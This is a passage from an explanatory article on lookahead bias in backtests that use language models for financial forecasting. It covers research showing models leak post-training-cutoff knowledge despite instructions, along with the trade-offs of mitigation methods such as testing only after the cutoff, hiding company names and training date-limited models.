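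Even a small error rate in excluding later facts would affect many forecasts. Suppose 30 facts from after the cutoff bear on a forecast, and the model has an independent 98% chance of excluding each one. The chance that it excludes all 30 is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so nearly half of such forecasts would use at least one fact from after the cutoff.

In a test closer to what the instruction requires, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman paired American presidents with events and had the model label each combination as chronologically possible or impossible. GPT-4.1 was more than 90% accurate in the basic version, which is much better than it did at sorting long lists but still too low for the example above. They consider the results discouraging for backtests that rely on an instruction, because screening out everything a model knows about later years is probably far more complex than these exercises.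 Reasoning models did much better, which weakens that argument, at least for facts whose dates the model can write down and check.

Writing down dates can't solve the whole problem. A model trained on years of praise for a company may predict that it will do well without recalling any particular event that it could date and exclude. This may partly explain why instructions to ignore later information fail in practice. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite two earlier studies, by Sarkar and Vafa and by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, that found later information leaking into answers despite such instructions.

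The alternatives all have costs:

- Researchers can test only on events after the model's training data ends. This is simple and secure, but for a new model it leaves very little time to test.
- They can hide company names. Glasserman and Lin found that this worked for headlines, while other researchers found that models could still identify companies in long documents.
- They can train separate models on text from before each cutoff. This shuts out later information most reliably, but it takes a lot of computing and requires documents with trustworthy dates.

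The person who runs a backtest usually also checks it. A useful check is to compare the model's accuracy before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop suggests that the earlier predictions relied on outcomes in the training data, although a change in the market could also cause one. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman warn that such leakage can lead to disappointing results outside the backtest, but they don't document any investor's losses.
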